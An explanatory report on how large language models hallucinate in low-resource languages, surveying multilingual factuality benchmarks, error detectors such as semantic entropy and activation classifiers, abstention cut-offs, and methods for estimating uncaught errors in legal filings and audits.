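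In *Poly-FEVER* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used Google's translation service to translate 77,973 English claims into ten other languages, including Amharic, Georgian and Tamil. The models had to label each claim true or false from memory, a task on which random guessing would be right about half the time. ChatGPT 3.5 was right 66 per cent of the time in English and 45 per cent in Arabic. With a reworded prompt, its accuracy rose to 61 per cent in Arabic and fell to 64 per cent in English, narrowing the gap from about 20 points to less than 4. The same change lowered its accuracy in Tamil from 56 to 41 per cent.

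A gap that nearly disappears with a new prompt is a poor measure of a model's factual knowledge in Arabic. Some of the other scores are also hard to interpret as measures of knowledge. Llama 2 70B was right on only 19 per cent of Tamil claims, far below chance, which may mean that it often failed to give a usable answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower in English (48 per cent) than in Japanese (55 per cent). Zhang and colleagues also counted Google results for the claims and found that languages with more results tended to have higher accuracy. Because the scores are so close to chance, this pattern is weak evidence about the effect of written records.

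### Why the results disagree

The six main tests differ in what they count and where their questions come from.

| Test | What it measures | Source of questions or claims | Result outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ul Islam and colleagues | Errors per token in long answers | Each language's Wikipedia | No correlation with digital resources |
| Thoresen and Smart | Errors per token and per answer, with the text supplied | Wikipedia articles | More errors, most in Icelandic |
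| Terdalkar and colleagues | Correct answers to short questions and exercises | Mostly translated from English | Lower scores in Indian languages |
| Ralethe and Buys | Spotting planted errors | Parallel government pages | 9 to 16 points lower |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Naming the type of a planted error | Translated from English | Lower, especially in Hindi |
| Zhang and colleagues | Judging claims true or false | Translated from English | Often near chance |

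The difference between long and short answers probably matters most. In a long answer the model chooses which facts to mention, while a short question asks for one particular fact. Suppose there are 100 facts worth knowing about a subject. Asked an open question in English, a model mentions 80 and gets 72 right. Asked in a smaller language, it mentions 20 and gets 18 right. Its error rate is 10 per cent in both languages. If the model knows only the facts it stated correctly, it would score 72 per cent in English and 18 per cent in the smaller language on a quiz covering all 100. So ul Islam and colleagues could find no gap between these languages while Terdalkar and colleagues found a large one, and both would be right. GPT-5.4 behaved somewhat like this with obscure subjects, leaving out more facts without stating many more false ones.

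Counting errors per answer can reverse a comparison between languages. If each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error, compared with 23 per cent for an answer with 5 claims. A model that writes longer answers in English would therefore look worse in English, even if its claims were equally reliable in both languages. This cannot explain the Icelandic results, because Thoresen and Smart found more errors in Icelandic by both measures. Their uncorrected detector and the difficulty of reading Icelandic are more likely causes of some of that gap.

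Scores also depend on where the questions come from. A translated question asks about the same fact in every language, so a lower score in Odia is not due to a harder subject. But translation can garble a question, and the facts may interest English speakers more than Odia speakers. On questions about India, Krutrim-2, a model built for Indian languages, slightly outperformed larger general models that had beaten it on general facts. Questions drawn from local articles are closer to what speakers might ask, but the Sindhi and Hebrew questions then cover different facts, and one set may be easier. None of these tests can include facts that nobody has written down.

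ul Islam and colleagues used only small models, which could have hidden a pattern if those models were poor in every language. The other studies give only partial support for that explanation. In *BHRAM-IL* and on the Icelandic questions, small models had some of the largest gaps, the opposite of what one would expect if weakness everywhere concealed the differences. A larger model could still do better in English without improving as much in Sindhi, and testing larger models on the same Sindhi questions would show whether that happens.

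These results make it likely that models have less factual knowledge in languages with less digital text, and that small models detect fewer errors in those languages. They do not establish that each sentence a model writes in such a language is more likely to be false. The answer to a specific question in a low-resource language deserves more suspicion than the answer to an open one, because an open question can more easily be answered without the facts the model lacks.

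### The gap in 2026 models

The newest models in these six tests date from 2025, so the tests cannot show how large the gap is now. The best evidence on later models comes from two studies of African languages. In Azime and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 lost about five points when judging health claims. In Afolabi and colleagues' test of national statistics, which included GPT-5.6, the language of the question mattered much less than the country it was about.

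These results suggest that language alone now lowers performance less for the strongest models than it did for the small models of 2024 and 2025, at least in the languages tested. But neither study gives a hallucination rate, because one measures a model's skill as a judge and the other counts refusals as wrong answers.

Refusals matter even more for frontier models, because the model that knows the most facts does not necessarily make the fewest false statements. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results for Claude Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis. The model ranked first for recalling facts but only 15th on a measure of how often models answer wrongly instead of refusing or admitting that they don't know.

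Those rankings are not divided by language, but the same distinction between wrong answers and refusals applies to any multilingual score. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly in English and 80 per cent in Hausa. If it declines to answer the rest, it makes no false statements in either language, but if it guesses wrong on all of them, it makes twice as many in Hausa as in English. Readers could tell which had happened only if the system card, the report that a laboratory publishes with a new model, gave wrong answers and refusals separately for each language.

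## Detecting errors without any record

Every check described so far compares a model's answer with something outside the model, such as a judgment, a registry or an encyclopedia article. Some detectors use only the model and look for signs of guessing in how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question, or in the numbers it computes while it writes. If those signs are as clear in Bengali as in English, a detector could flag doubtful answers about facts that nobody has put online.

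### Comparing repeated answers

A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The answers tend to agree on facts that the training text repeated often and to differ on details the model is guessing. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this to detect errors. They had GPT-3 write a biography, then 20 more of the same person at a higher randomness setting. A language model then judged whether each of the 20 supported each sentence of the first, scoring 0 for yes and 1 for no. A sentence's score is the average of its 20 judgments, so one that 15 of the 20 biographies fail to support scores 0.75 and is probably false.

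The researchers tested this on 238 biographies containing 1,908 sentences, 73 per cent of which had at least one error. The biographies' scores correlated at 0.78 with human marks. The correlation was 0.86 when the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. Repeated answers therefore came fairly close to a real record, although the test left out very obscure people.

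The biographies averaged eight sentences, so checking each one required generating 20 more and making about 160 comparisons. Using only four samples lowered the correlation to 0.76. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, includes a less computationally demanding comparison, which counts how often each word, or a close synonym, appears across the samples. Repeated answers were also less likely to be wrong in the legal test of Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

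### Measuring the spread of meanings

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. The spread across the groups is the semantic entropy:

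semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group *c*, and the sum runs over all the groups. P(c) can be calculated from the model's word probabilities. A user who sees only the text can instead estimate it as the share of sampled answers in each group, which worked about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Irion County, Texas, which is Mertzon. Six answers are Mertzon in various wordings, three are San Angelo and one is Sherwood. The entropy of these shares (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers were Mertzon and 2.30 if they were ten different towns. A measure based on wording alone could also give 2.30 for ten differently phrased answers that all meant Mertzon.

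The grouping can go wrong. One model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put the two dates in separate groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording.

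Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs or make it more sensitive. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports the same performance with 41 per cent fewer samples on average. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) replace the word probabilities with the raw scores from which a model calculates them, and report better detection in cases where semantic entropy fails.

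### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. According to *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell were among the first to show, in 2023, that a simple classifier could use activations to predict whether a statement was true more reliably than the model's stated confidence did.

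To build an error-detecting classifier, researchers collect a model's answers to many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the model's activations for each answer. They then train a small neural network to predict the mark from the activations. The trained classifier can score a new answer without a reference text or repeated sampling.

### Accuracy and detection in five languages

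Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested all three methods in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used four open models from the Mistral and LLaMA families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In three tasks, the models had to name a place's capital, country or official language. Each of these tasks had about 2,500 questions per language, which GPT-4o-mini had translated from English. The researchers checked a sample of the translations and found about 90 per cent correct. The other two tasks were multiple-choice exam questions in science and the humanities, with no Urdu version.

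The classifier used activations from the model's last layer at the first token of the answer. For each task and language, it was trained on 80 per cent of the answers and tested on the other 20 per cent. The table gives the four models' average accuracy, followed by the classifier's average AUROC.

| Task | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% / 0.79 | 64% / 0.75 | 32% / 0.71 | 28% / 0.74 | 26% / 0.70 |
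| Countries | 78% / 0.84 | 51% / 0.90 | 34% / 0.76 | 28% / 0.82 | 27% / 0.79 |
| Official languages | 81% / 0.83 | 74% / 0.86 | 41% / 0.83 | 31% / 0.82 | 38% / 0.86 |
| Science exams | 61% / 0.80 | 54% / 0.75 | 42% / 0.70 | 42% / 0.66 | not tested |
| Humanities exams | 66% / 0.79 | 56% / 0.75 | 46% / 0.66 | 42% / 0.62 | not tested |

On the three factual tasks, accuracy was 49 to 66 per cent lower in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English. The average AUROC was at most 11 per cent lower, and on the official languages task it was higher in Urdu than in English. The largest drop in AUROC for any one model on these tasks was 19 per cent, for LLaMA 70B on the capitals task in Hindi.

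Detection weakened more on the exams, where the average AUROC fell by 12 to 22 per cent in Hindi and Bengali. For the smallest model in Bengali, the average was 0.52 in science and 0.51 in the humanities, barely better than chance.

Percentage falls in AUROC also understate how much the detector worsened, because a useless detector still has an AUROC of 0.5. On the humanities exams, the classifier's margin over chance shrank from 0.29 in English to 0.12 in Bengali, a loss of 59 per cent. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy, so the models' own margin shrank from 41 points to 17, which is the same proportional loss. This is probably partly because more of the right answers in Bengali were lucky guesses, which a detector that looks for guessing can't tell from unlucky ones. On capitals in Urdu, however, the classifier lost only 31 per cent of its margin while accuracy fell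 by 66 per cent, so the main finding still holds for factual recall.

The two sampling methods were weaker overall. On capitals, semantic entropy averaged 0.71 in English and 0.59 to 0.61 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. A word-counting version of SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.74 in English and 0.65 to 0.67 in the other three languages. However, its scores for the two Mistral models varied widely when the researchers changed the number of samples.

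The automatic marking also adds some doubt, because it counted an answer as right only if it contained the reference answer. On capital-city questions in languages other than English, people agreed with these marks in only 80 to 82 per cent of sampled cases. Most of the mistakes were correct answers marked wrong because they were spelled differently, such as a second Bengali spelling of Kingstown. So the models were probably somewhat more accurate than the table shows, and the classifier learned from some incorrect marks.

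### Why detection might be more stable than accuracy

Datta and colleagues suggest that detecting an error is easier than writing an answer. To write an answer, a model must repeatedly choose from a large vocabulary of tokens. Text in Bengali or Urdu usually breaks into more tokens, which were also rarer in training, so the model spreads its probability over more candidates. A detector chooses between only two options, right and wrong, in every language.

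This spread, measured as entropy over the first token of the answer, rose from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu when the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model answered questions about capitals. When the classifier judged the same model's answers about countries, its own entropy was nearly the same in English (0.30) and Urdu (0.34).

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Stable entropy shows that the classifier was about equally decisive in both languages, but its accuracy could still differ between them. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. On questions about countries, LLaMA 8B's entropy was slightly lower in Urdu than in English, yet its accuracy fell from 77 to 32 per cent. Something other than a wider spread of candidate tokens must have caused most of those errors.

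### Classifiers trained only on English

The table shows results for classifiers trained and tested on answers in the same language. When Datta and colleagues trained classifiers only on English answers, the average AUROC on the factual tasks was between 0.52 and 0.64 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, which is 24 to 38 per cent below the English score. The lowest of these scores is close to chance. Training on all the languages together nearly restored the original results.

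They illustrate the problem with an invented case in which each answer's activations reduce to one number. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and right ones around 5, so a classifier trained on them learns to label positive numbers "right". In Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and right ones around −10. The Urdu answers are just as easy to separate, but the English rule misclassifies almost all of them.

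Transfer from English doesn't always fail so badly. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained classifiers for six models in English or Arabic and tested them in the other language. Performance always dropped, but the classifiers remained useful for some models, and they worked better for general multilingual models than for ones built mainly for Arabic. The researchers rescaled the measurements separately in each language, which requires sample answers but no marks. This may have helped, though rescaling alone could not fix a reversal like the one in the Urdu example.

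### Weaker detection in Bangla and Amharic

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MultiHaluDet*, found a clearer decline across languages. Their detector follows activations through many layers instead of reading only the last one, and combines several classifiers. They tested it on two question sets that Gemini 2.5 Flash had translated from English into French, Bangla (another name for Bengali) and Amharic. These are its AUROC scores with Mistral 7B:

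| Question set | English | French | Bangla | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.876 | 0.758 |

Scores with LLaMA 2 7B were similar. The best rival method did much worse in Amharic, at 0.62 on HaluEval and 0.54 on TriviaQA. Alvi and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' limited factual knowledge in Amharic, which leaves less useful information in the activations.

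The scores are hard to compare directly with those of Datta and colleagues, who judged each model's own answers. In *MultiHaluDet*, the model processed answers that the researchers supplied. For TriviaQA, the right answers came from the original question set and the wrong ones from a small language model, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. That could explain some of the near-perfect English scores. The paper doesn't specify whether the classifiers saw translated examples during training.

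The decline still matters, because Datta and colleagues tested no language with as little digital text as Amharic. Bengali has far more speakers and written material than most languages in which records are hardest to find, so stable detection of factual errors in Bengali is weak evidence about detection in Wolof or Quechua.

### Where the marked answers come from

A classifier needs no record when it checks an answer, but it is trained on answers that were marked using records. Datta and colleagues trained on about 2,000 marked answers for each factual task, language and model. Alansari and colleagues used about 600, which GPT-4o marked against reference answers. Anyone who replaces the model can reuse the reference answers but has to collect and mark the new model's answers, because its activations follow a different pattern.

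That still saves a lot of work. A university could gather 2,000 reliable facts in Urdu once, train a classifier on them, and use it to score millions of answers.

Some methods avoid marking answers by hand. Thoresen and Smart used deliberately altered answers, but these started from Wikipedia articles and so depended on a record too. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. Semantic entropy is calculated from the model's own repeated answers, so nobody has to mark them. These classifiers also worked better on unfamiliar kinds of question than ones trained to predict correctness.

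Someone must still decide how suspicious an answer has to be before the detector flags it. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers, so it doesn't show where to set that cut-off. In Alansari and colleagues' study, models gave Arabic tokens systematically lower probabilities than English ones, so a probability cut-off chosen on English answers would flag too many Arabic ones. Setting the cut-off properly for Arabic requires a sample of Arabic answers marked as right or wrong.

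The marked questions also differ from the ones people most need the detector for. Questions about capitals and official languages are easy to mark because the answers are in public databases, but unreported court rulings are not. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier performed worse when it was trained on a different set of questions from the one it was tested on. Nobody can measure how well a classifier works on unrecorded facts without first establishing some of them another way, for instance by sending someone to the court registry.

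### Errors that the model repeats

Comparing answers can't expose an error that appears in all of them. If a model outputs ten answers that all give San Angelo as the capital of Irion County, the semantic entropy is zero, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts. They acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model has learned a falsehood from its training data.

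*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap by sampling 15 extra answers to each question and separating errors that appeared in every answer from errors that varied. As models grew larger, the varying errors became much less common, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of English questions.

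| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Activation classifier | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Activation classifier with a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than chance on repeated errors because some correct answers varied slightly and so were rated more suspicious than the errors. Activation classifiers did less well on repeated errors but still worked. Adding activations from a second model that read the same answer improved detection, because different models tend to repeat different errors. A larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which one Qwen model had repeated an error.

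Checking a claim against a second model may help less when few records of the fact exist. If the only page in Twi about an election is a faulty machine translation, two models trained on it could both repeat the mistake and show every sign of having learned a fact.

### Users who cannot see the activations

Developers of most leading commercial models don't let customers read the activations. Alvi and colleagues note that their detector cannot work directly on GPT-4 or Claude for this reason. The developers themselves could run such a detector and show its score beside each answer. A newspaper or court that wants an independent check has only the text, so it has to use the sampling methods, which did worse in Datta and colleagues' test, and pay for every extra answer.

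Another option is to have an open model read the commercial model's answer and measure how the open model responds. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the wrong model's uncertainty. Manakul and colleagues got poor results when they tried it with word probabilities. An open LLaMA model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.22 with human ratings of GPT-3's biographies, compared with 0.57 for GPT-3's own probabilities.

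Activations may work better than probabilities here. Tan and colleagues used only another model's activations to detect a Qwen model's repeated errors on science questions. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.87, depending on the second model, compared with 0.83 using the Qwen model's own activations. The test was in English, and both models were open. In a low-resource language, an open model may have learned even less about the subject than the commercial model it is used to check.

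### Withholding doubtful answers

A system can use any of these signals to abstain, or decline to answer, when the risk of error looks too high. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on balancing errors against rejected cases. A stricter cut-off prevents more false answers but also withholds more true ones.

In this example, a model answers 28 of 100 Bengali questions about capitals correctly, as in Datta and colleagues' test. The flagging rates are illustrative, but a detector with an AUROC of about 0.74 could plausibly reach them. A lenient cut-off flags 65 per cent of wrong answers and 30 per cent of right ones. A strict cut-off flags 90 per cent of wrong answers and 65 per cent of right ones.

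| Cut-off | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Share of shown answers that are right | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 72 | 28% | 0 |
| Lenient | 20 | 25 | 44% | 8 |
| Strict | 10 | 7 | 58% | 18 |

The strict cut-off removes nine in ten false answers, but it also removes nearly two thirds of the correct ones, and about four in ten of the remaining answers are false. Equally good detectors therefore don't give users equally reliable answers when the models' error rates differ.

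Common ways of scoring abstention can hide the loss. *CausalAbstain* (2025) counts a decision as correct if the model gives a right answer or abstains when its answer would have been wrong. In the Bengali example, a model that refused all 100 questions would score 72. A model using the lenient cut-off would score about 66, although it would give the user 20 right answers instead of none.

Abstention has also worked less well in low-resource languages. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) found that the accuracy of existing methods dropped by 8.4 per cent on average in such languages with Aya 13B, a multilingual model. Having the model comment on its proposed answer in related languages improved its decisions about when to abstain by up to 9.2 per cent. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, instead used agreement across languages to decide when a model should answer.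 The method improved accuracy by 71.2 per cent in Bengali and 15.5 per cent in English, relative to the same models without it.

Developers can also train a model to abstain instead of filtering its answers afterwards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of such training comes largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to withhold them. A separate filter lets its operator change the cut-off without retraining the model. A health service might choose a strict cut-off for drug doses, because a nurse can look up a withheld answer in the national guideline. A looser one might suit questions about a local court ruling that no database holds, because the user may have nowhere else to look it up, and an answer marked as doubtful could at least suggest which registry to call.

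## Estimating the errors nobody catches

A detector that works equally well in two languages can still miss three times as many errors in one of them. On average, the four small open models that Datta and colleagues tested answered 77 per cent of questions about capitals correctly in English and 28 per cent in Bengali. If a hypothetical detector flagged 70 per cent of wrong answers and 30 per cent of right ones in both languages, it would miss about 7 errors in every 100 English answers and 22 in every 100 Bengali answers.

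Of 100 English answers, 23 are wrong, and the detector misses about 7 of them. It also accepts 54 of the 77 right answers, so 11 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. Of 100 Bengali answers, 72 are wrong, and the detector misses about 22 of them. It also accepts 20 of the 28 right answers, so 52 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong.

If a detector with sensitivity *s* and false alarm rate *a* doesn't flag an answer, the odds that the answer is wrong are multiplied by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *a*), which is about 0.43 here. The odds fall from 0.30 to 0.13 in English and from 2.57 to 1.10 in Bengali. Because the multiplier is the same for both languages, the odds remain 8.6 times higher in Bengali after the check. To reduce the share of unflagged Bengali answers that are wrong to 11 per cent without more false alarms, the detector would have to catch about 96.5 per cent of wrong Bengali answers.

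Some larger or newer models have a narrower gap between languages. The table shows the same assumed detector applied to LLaMA 70B's results on science exams and to GPT-5.2's judgments of health claims, which Azime and colleagues tested.

| Test | Accuracy | Undetected errors per 100 answers | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, English | 77% | 7 | 11% |
| Capitals, Bengali | 28% | 22 | 52% |
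| Science exams, English | 74% | 8 | 13% |
| Science exams, Bengali | 64% | 11 | 19% |
| Health claims, English | 83% | 5 | 8% |
| Health claims, ten African languages | 79% | 6 | 10% |

The exam figures probably understate the difference, because the real detector was weaker in Bengali. Its AUROC for LLaMA 70B fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. The GPT-5.2 figures measure how well a model judges a claim when given the right document, which is easier than recalling a fact.

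The gap between countries can still be wide. In Afolabi and colleagues' test, even the strongest 2026 models got 28 or 29 per cent of Nigerian statistics right. If all the failures were false statements rather than refusals, the assumed detector would miss 21 or 22 errors per 100 answers about Nigeria.

### What a count of court cases leaves out

The best-known count of AI errors in real use is a database of court decisions that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in the spring of 2025. It had 116 cases from 12 countries that May (Willison, 2025), 1,545 cases by 4 June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases, or 68 per cent, came from the United States and the rest from dozens of other countries,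 according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company.

Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains that he generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and discussed it in more than a passing reference. The database does not try to cover all false citations. An error enters it only if someone notices the error, a judge writes about it and Charlotin can find the decision:

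expected count = filings with errors × share noticed × share written about × share findable

Suppose lawyers in each of two countries file 1,000 documents containing false citations. In the first, opponents or judges notice half of them, judges mention half of those in decisions, and 80 per cent of those decisions are online. The database would gain 200 cases. In the second, the shares are 20, 20 and 25 per cent, and the database would gain 10. A reader comparing the counts would wrongly conclude that the first country had a problem 20 times as large. A low count can therefore mean few errors, little use of AI, weak checking or unpublished rulings.

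Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible in the United States. Coverage also varies within the country. A post by the UNC Law Library gives three counts of American decisions from early June 2026. The Lexis and Westlaw counts cover decisions that carry the publisher's warning about unverified citations.

| Source | Federal decisions | State decisions |
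|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 |

Westlaw had about 90 per cent as many federal decisions as Charlotin but only 45 per cent as many state ones. State courts hear far more cases than federal courts, yet all three sources list more federal decisions. The simplest explanation is that federal rulings are easier to find, though federal litigants may also use AI more or make more mistakes with it.

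Searches elsewhere have the same limits. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling. The count includes this case because the companies litigated in London. If they had gone to a state High Court in Nigeria, the court's judgment might never have reached a searchable collection.

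The count also depends on who has the means to check. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School analysed the database's cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and attributed the hallucinations to the plaintiff's lawyers in 56 per cent of cases and to the defendant's in 31 per cent. Plaintiffs' lawyers may make more of these errors, or defendants may more often be able to pay someone to check the other side's citations.

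Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Better tools are a plausible cause, since checking whether each case exists would remove the most obvious fakes. But courts take time to rule on filings, so the most recent figures may rise. Errors may also have become harder to notice. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Such errors take longer to check than invented cases, so the database probably misses more of them.

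### Questions that need a known answer

Benchmarks have a similar flaw. Researchers can't mark an answer unless they know the right one, so they leave out facts without good records. For the 30-language study, ul Islam and colleagues used only longer Wikipedia articles that several people had edited, and told GPT-4 to write questions that the article's text could fully answer. In a sample from five widely used languages, 98 per cent of the questions met that condition.

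The filter introduced a bias, but there was a good reason for it. If short articles had been included, the detector would have counted more true statements as hallucinations.

An invented example shows how the filter can hide a gap between languages. Suppose a model errs on 8 per cent of questions about well-documented facts and 30 per cent of all other questions, whatever the language. If 80 per cent of the questions people ask in English concern well-documented facts, the overall error rate in English is 12.4 per cent. If only 20 per cent do in a smaller language, the rate there is 25.6 per cent. A benchmark built from good articles would report 8 per cent for both languages. That figure would be accurate for the benchmark's own questions, but speakers of the smaller language would get wrong answers about twice as often as English speakers.

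Measuring what the benchmark leaves out requires starting from the answers people receive and finding out which ones are false. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because they come from the same articles.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to run the ordinary check on a random sample of answers, then have experts investigate every answer in the sample as thoroughly as they can. If they find that 10 of 500 answers passed the ordinary check but are false, the estimated rate of undetected errors is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 3.7 per cent.

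The sample must represent all the answers people rely on, including those that nobody disputed. A sample of citations that opponents challenged would miss the errors nobody caught. The experts must also be able to settle every claim, which is the harder condition where records are poor. If they can't resolve 100 of the 500 answers, the undetected error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 2 to 22 per cent, depending on how many of those 100 are wrong. Reporting that range is more honest than dropping the unresolved answers, which probably have the thinnest records.

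Estimating how often a rare error occurs takes a large sample. İlter's audit of survey papers found 13 fabricated references but did not recheck the 8,645 references that an automated search had verified. If a random recheck of 300 of those found no fabrications, the true rate among them could still be as high as about 1 per cent. That is about 86 missed fabrications, more than six times as many as the audit found. Lowering this upper limit to 13 would take about 2,000 rechecks, also with no fabrications found.

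*PaperAnchor* (2026), a study of numbers in text written by AI agents, includes an audit of this kind, though of 122 selected entries. People recomputed the numbers from the raw files and found 16 errors. Two AI models that had audited the numbers without seeing each other's verdicts caught 10 of the 16 and raised three false alarms. A study that treated the models' verdicts as the truth would have missed the other six errors. The people could find them because they had the raw data, the equivalent of a complete set of law reports.

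### Comparing two independent checkers

The overlap between two checkers' findings also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many reappear in a second catch. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces the version for errors in a text to the mathematician George Pólya.

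Suppose a text contains *e* errors. One proofreader finds a share *p* of them and another finds a share *q*. The first finds about *a* = *pe* errors and the second about *b* = *qe*. If they work independently, both find about *c* = *pqe*. Multiplying *a* by *b* and dividing by *c* cancels the unknown shares:

e ≈ ab / c

Suppose two lawyers each check the same 1,000 answers. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain undetected, or about 1 per cent of the answers. The overlap also gives each lawyer's sensitivity. The first caught 20 of the 30 errors that the second found, or 67 per cent, and the second caught 20 of the first's 40, or 50 per cent.

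A variant, the Chapman estimate, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1, works better for small numbers and gives 59.5 here. Chance alone gives a margin of error of about 10 either way. Klazar proved that Pólya's estimate becomes more reliable as the number of errors grows, if the proofreaders are independent.

That condition is likely to fail where records are missing. Suppose the 1,000 answers also contain 40 errors about rulings held only in a distant registry that neither lawyer can visit. Their lists and the estimate of 60 stay the same, but the true total is now 100, and 50 errors remain undetected. The method estimates only the errors that at least one checker had some chance of finding, so it would understate the problem most in the places with the poorest records. Sending one of the checkers to the registry or pairing a lawyer with a local court clerk would help. Two language models that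 learned from the same web pages would be a poor pair of checkers.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to the "ghost" animals that appear in wildlife surveys when a laboratory misreads a genetic sample. Nobody catches a ghost twice, so it raises the counts but not the overlap. If each lawyer also flags 10 true answers that the other accepts, the estimate rises from 60 to 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. Someone has to confirm the flagged errors before applying the formula, and that again requires records.

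Capture–recapture could be applied to the three American counts of court decisions if we knew how much they overlap, but the UNC post does not say. Even with the overlap, the method would estimate only how many published decisions discuss hallucinations. It would leave out errors that nobody noticed, because they appear on none of the lists.

### Planting false citations

An organisation can measure the share of errors a check catches by planting errors and counting how many the check finds. Dividing the number of real errors found by that share gives an estimate of the total.

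*To Err Is Human* (2025) provides the numbers for such a calculation, although it is about mistakes in published AI research papers, not hallucinations. An automatic checker caught 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes. In 60 randomly chosen papers it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. If real mistakes are as easy to catch as planted ones, those papers contained about 263 / 0.6 = 438 mistakes. The checker would have missed about 175, or nearly three per paper.

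*Who Checks the Citations?* applies the method to law. The researchers took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and altered some of the citations. They also added rulings that language models had misstated. The full set contains 1,107 false citations. An AI agent running on GPT-5 caught 84.4 per cent of the errors in the test portion, but only 40.8 per cent of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different setup, caught 62.8 per cent, and 76.1 per cent of its flags were right. Both systems' flags would probably be right less often in ordinary filings, where false citations are much rarer.

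The GPT-5 agent's sensitivity varied with the kind of error. The agent caught 95 per cent of altered quotations and 83 per cent of misstated rulings, but only 53 per cent of wrong page numbers. Paywalls directly reduced its sensitivity to wrong page numbers, because the page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and Lexis. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

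The method assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Some planted errors were probably easier to catch, because the researchers made up citations by using law report series that don't exist, and a chatbot is more likely to name a real series. The researchers also left about a tenth of the briefs' citations unaltered because CourtListener, the free database, did not hold them. The result is therefore weak evidence about false citations in areas of law that free databases cover badly.

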